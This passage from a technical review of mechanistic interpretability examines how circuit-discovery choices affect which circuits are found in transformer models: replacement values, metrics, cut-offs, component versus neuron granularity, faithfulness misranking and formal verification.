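| Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

On the greater-than task, choosing circuits by replacing activations with zeros did no better than chance. However, the comparison favours replacing them with values from other prompts, because the behaviour score also uses such values. It is therefore stronger evidence that the schemes disagree than evidence of which one is right. Zeros did better than means on IOI, and only zeros recovered the correct circuits in the compiled models that Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC.

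### Prompts and token positions

Patching detects only information that differs between the two prompts. This is why the Induction heads ranked lower in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' noising scores for IOI when the counterfactual swapped the two names than when it used unrelated names. The choice of which prompt supplies the base run also matters, because noising and denoising can rank the same heads very differently.

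Automated methods usually give each connection a single score, or a single decision to keep or cut it, for all token positions. If a connection raises the logit by 3 at one position and lowers it by 3 at another, its effects sum to 0. A connection that matters at only one position is also kept at all the others. In IOI, UNPACK gave the repeated name's first mention about three times as much credit as its second, a difference that a total over positions would not show.

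### Metrics and cut-offs

A logit difference compares chosen tokens, while KL divergence compares whole distributions. If a circuit raises the logits of both names in an IOI prompt by 2, the logit difference stays the same, but both names become more probable and all other words less probable. When ACDC used the logit difference, it dropped the Negative Name Movers because removing them improved the score.

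The choice of metric affected Geng and colleagues' results less than the replacement value did. They also tested ten small models with built-in circuits. Across all fourteen tasks, when the replacement values came from other prompts, KL divergence misranked 3.7% of circuit pairs, the logit difference 6.1% and the difference in probability 5.2%. Using several metrics gives limited protection against misranking. On the four language-model tasks, the worse circuit scored better on all three metrics in 5,809 of 151,605 comparisons.

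A cut-off turns graded scores into a list, which can depend on details unrelated to the model. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. To find out whether an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero use the same attention heads, they counted the connections through each of the 1,024 heads in each model's circuits and kept the ten heads with the most.

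On proofs that both models got right, the two lists shared about eight heads in ten, a Jaccard overlap of 0.666 (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists). But many heads had equal counts, and the software broke ties by head number, which tended to select the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a shared head in ten.

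They also ranked the heads by a gradient method similar to EAP-IG, applied to individual weights. This ranking had no ties among its top ten, and the overlap was 0.0059, compared with 0.0053 for random lists. To check that the method finds weights that matter, they ablated the highest-ranked ones. In 16 of 18 cases, this raised the loss more than ablating matched random weights. A count of connections has no such link to the model's performance, since a head can have many weak connections.

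The low overlap doesn't show that the two models work differently either. Heads with the same number can do different jobs in separately trained models, so the two lists could have nothing in common even if the models used identical mechanisms.

In another comparison, Sheng and Fu ranked by circuit size models with three kinds of starting point for reinforcement learning. The ranking changed when they raised the cut-off, the maximum loss allowed for a pruned circuit, from 0.04 to 0.08.

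### Components or neurons

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers with circuits made of single MLP neurons. They used six tasks, including addition, IOI and science exam questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit consists of the units selected in at least half of the examples.

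They measured consistency as the share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they zeroed a task's circuit and recorded how much accuracy on that task fell, then subtracted the average fall on the same task when they zeroed the other five tasks' circuits instead. They did this with both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP).

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
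|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median, %) | 88.6 | 78.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Specificity (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of components hardly changed from one example to the next, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing its own. Neuron circuits were specific to their task, but they included only a small part of what the method selected on any one example. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons.

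The component circuits have low specificity partly because they contain so many of the model's MLP layers. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP layers, so a circuit with a tenth of the components has 23. MLP layers made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in both Gemma models. If about 21 of the 23 components are MLP layers, any two such circuits must share at least 16 MLP layers. Setting that many layers to zero would probably ruin the model's performance on any task, and accuracy can't fall below zero, so removing either of two very different circuits could appear equally harmful.

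Addition was an exception when Li and Subramani removed only the components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked. On average over the models, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. For this test, they used a stricter rule that counted a component as part of a circuit only if it was selected for every example. Component circuits can therefore contain parts that are fairly specific to a task, but most of each circuit consists of parts that many tasks need.

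### Different circuits for the same task

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task the same and varied only how common the words in the prompts were. Each prompt has five unrelated words, a target word and ten more words, then repeats the first five. The model should continue with the target. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, using words from each of four frequency bands separately and then a mixture of all four. They ran each extraction three times, with new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

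| Model | Overlap of circuits from the same band | Overlap of circuits from different bands | Benefit of band-specific connections that carries over to other bands (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81.4 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92.6 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94.4 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97.0 |

The first two columns of numbers are Jaccard overlaps between the circuits' connections. Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from repetitions within a band, but most of the variation was already present between those repetitions. In Pythia 1.4B, only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three repetitions. Even so, a circuit extracted from one set of prompts was about as accurate on the other sets from the same band as on the set it came from.

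For the last column, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in the circuits for all five conditions, then added those found for only one band. In Pythia 1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, while adding the same number of random connections raised it by 0.010. The connections that seemed specific to one band were therefore useful for the other bands too.

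The circuits were not completely interchangeable. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits from common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, because the circuits from rarer words keep more connections. Their analysis combines all token positions, so the frequency bands could still differ in the positions at which a connection matters.

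A coarser evaluation can hide how much a circuit leaves out. In source-level evaluation, a component with at least one selected connection keeps all its outgoing connections. When Pythia 1.4B kept only the connections common to all five conditions, its accuracy was 0.12. Source-level evaluation of the same connections gave an accuracy 0.85 higher. The 87% faithfulness of the original IOI circuit comes from a similarly coarse test.

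### Matching outputs with the wrong connections

Even a strict test of connections can accept more than one circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. The network combines the nodes by exclusive or (⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Node | Value |
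|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ |
| v₆ | 0 |

Nodes v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network's output is x₂. Node v₁ alone gives the same output. Nodes v₂ and v₄ together also give it, since x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂. These two circuits share no nodes, yet both match the network on every input, so we cannot choose between them by comparing outputs.

Pruning one component at a time can also stop too early. In the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃, removing any one node changes the output for some input, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that this kind of pruning always reaches a circuit with no unnecessary parts if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. This condition can fail in transformers because some components work against the answer.

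Replacement values can also make matches misleading. A circuit can lack a connection that the model uses and still give the right answer if the replacement happens to supply something similar. A better circuit may fail because the replacements give one of its components an input that it never gets in the full model. A score based on such runs partly measures how well a circuit works with the replacements.

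### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues also looked for misranked pairs among circuits that automated methods had found. They ran four methods 30 times on each of the four language-model tasks, made every circuit the same size as the published one, and compared only circuits from the same method and task. These are the results with replacement values from other prompts:

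| Method | Misranked pairs (%) | Average loss of behaviour in those pairs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained mask over connections | 13.2 | 1.96 |
| EAP | 15.9 | 1.82 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 0.87 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 1.10 |

A score unrelated to behaviour would misrank about half of all untied pairs, so faithfulness is informative but far from reliable. Most of the losses are small. The behaviour score comes from 100 prompts with three replacement prompts each, so one percentage point is 3 of the 300 runs. Chance differences between the two sets of prompts probably explain part of the misranking. Faithfulness and behaviour can also legitimately differ, because a small shift in probabilities may change the top answer while a larger shift elsewhere leaves it the same.

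"Worse" here means that a circuit gives the full model's answer less often, though its connections aren't necessarily wrong. On the Python documentation task, the published circuit agreed with the full model on only 34% of prompts, and the trained masks averaged 37%.

To test whether replacement values cause the misranking, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts. Some of these pairs used means or zeros as replacements. They restored the full model's activations on some of the connections outside the circuits, in the same places for both circuits in a pair. In 96 pairs, some choice of connections reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring the missing inputs of about 5% of the receivers, typically a single component, was enough to reverse it.

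The circuits stayed the same, so the reversals show that their ranking depends on what the excluded connections carry. But the search tried up to 50 random choices for each pair, which gave reversals many opportunities to occur by chance. Running the same search on pairs that faithfulness ranks correctly would show how easily any ranking reverses. Geng and colleagues also warn that the restored activations can contain information that the circuit could not have computed, so they don't propose restoration as a new way to score circuits.

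### Checks and their limits

A matched random baseline shows whether a result depends on the selected parts. Each of Bayat Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of connections. But circuits with few connections in common also did so, so passing this test doesn't make a circuit unique. Baselines also help in interpreting the overlap between circuits, which can be high by chance. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from the same model twice, the overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 for random circuits of the same size in the sparse model.

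A random baseline should have the same number of each kind of component as the circuit. Li and Subramani drew as many heads and as many MLP layers from outside the circuit as there were inside it. The component circuits for Boolean logic were highly consistent, but removing them did little more damage than removing the random set. This matching fails when a circuit contains most of a model's MLP layers, because too few remain outside it.

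Testing on held-out prompts shows whether a method has overfitted the examples it searched on. But these prompts usually come from the same templates and use the same counterfactual design, so they can't reveal information that both prompts in every pair share. Geng and colleagues found misranking even though they used separate prompts for discovery, scoring and testing.

Repeating a test with several replacement schemes can show whether the result depends on one of them, provided the model still works under each. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their test of band-specific connections using means and zeros as replacements. The table gives the rise in accuracy on a connection's own band and on the other bands.

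| Model | Values from other prompts | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.361 / 0.293 | 0.001 / 0.002 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.427 / 0.358 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.141 / 0.093 | 0.004 / 0.003 |

They attribute the small advantage on the connections' own band to the use of values from other prompts, because it was statistically significant only with that scheme. The table supports this less well than they suggest. Replacing values with zeros left these three models with almost no accuracy to compare. With means instead, the advantage in each model was more than twice as large as before, and a difference that isn't significant may still be real.

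Their positive control is a better argument for their conclusion. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules and used ablations to confirm that six of the models relied on different components for each rule. In those models, their procedure did find circuits that differed in both structure and function.

Agreement between independent methods would be strong evidence for a circuit, but it is often poor. In Li and Subramani's study, the component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the method influenced the result more than the task did. Methods can also support the same conclusion while choosing different connections. EAP-IG circuits for the copying task overlapped with ACDC's by only 0.28 to 0.60 but, like ACDC's, showed no consistent advantage on their own band.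 Even when methods agree, the evidence is weaker if they use the same prompt pairs, because they can miss the same things, or if they are gradient methods, which can share approximation errors.

Formal verification replaces a sample of inputs with a proof that covers a continuous range. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit robust around an input x if

‖circuit(z) − model(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within distance ε of x

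To prove this, they join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input and run a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output. They test small vision networks. The circuits are made of neurons for handwritten digits and of convolutional filters for the rest. The table compares this method with an ordinary pruning method that checks sample inputs.

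| Images | Average circuit size, sampled / verified | Sampled circuits that were robust (%) | Average time, sampled / verified (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5 | 0.23 / 2,971 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2 | 0.31 / 612 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6 | 0.11 / 991 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5 | 0.01 / 180 |

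All the verified circuits were robust and only slightly larger. In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues let the replacement values be any that the network can produce for a range of inputs. Of the circuits found with zeros or means, 33 to 63% were robust to this, depending on the images. With verification, all the circuits were again robust, but it took about 90 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10.

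The largest verified circuits had about 66 filters, and none of the networks was a language model. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. A proof would also cover only the outputs for inputs within the chosen range. In the example with six nodes, v₁ alone and the pair v₂ and v₄ would both pass, even if the range included every possible input.
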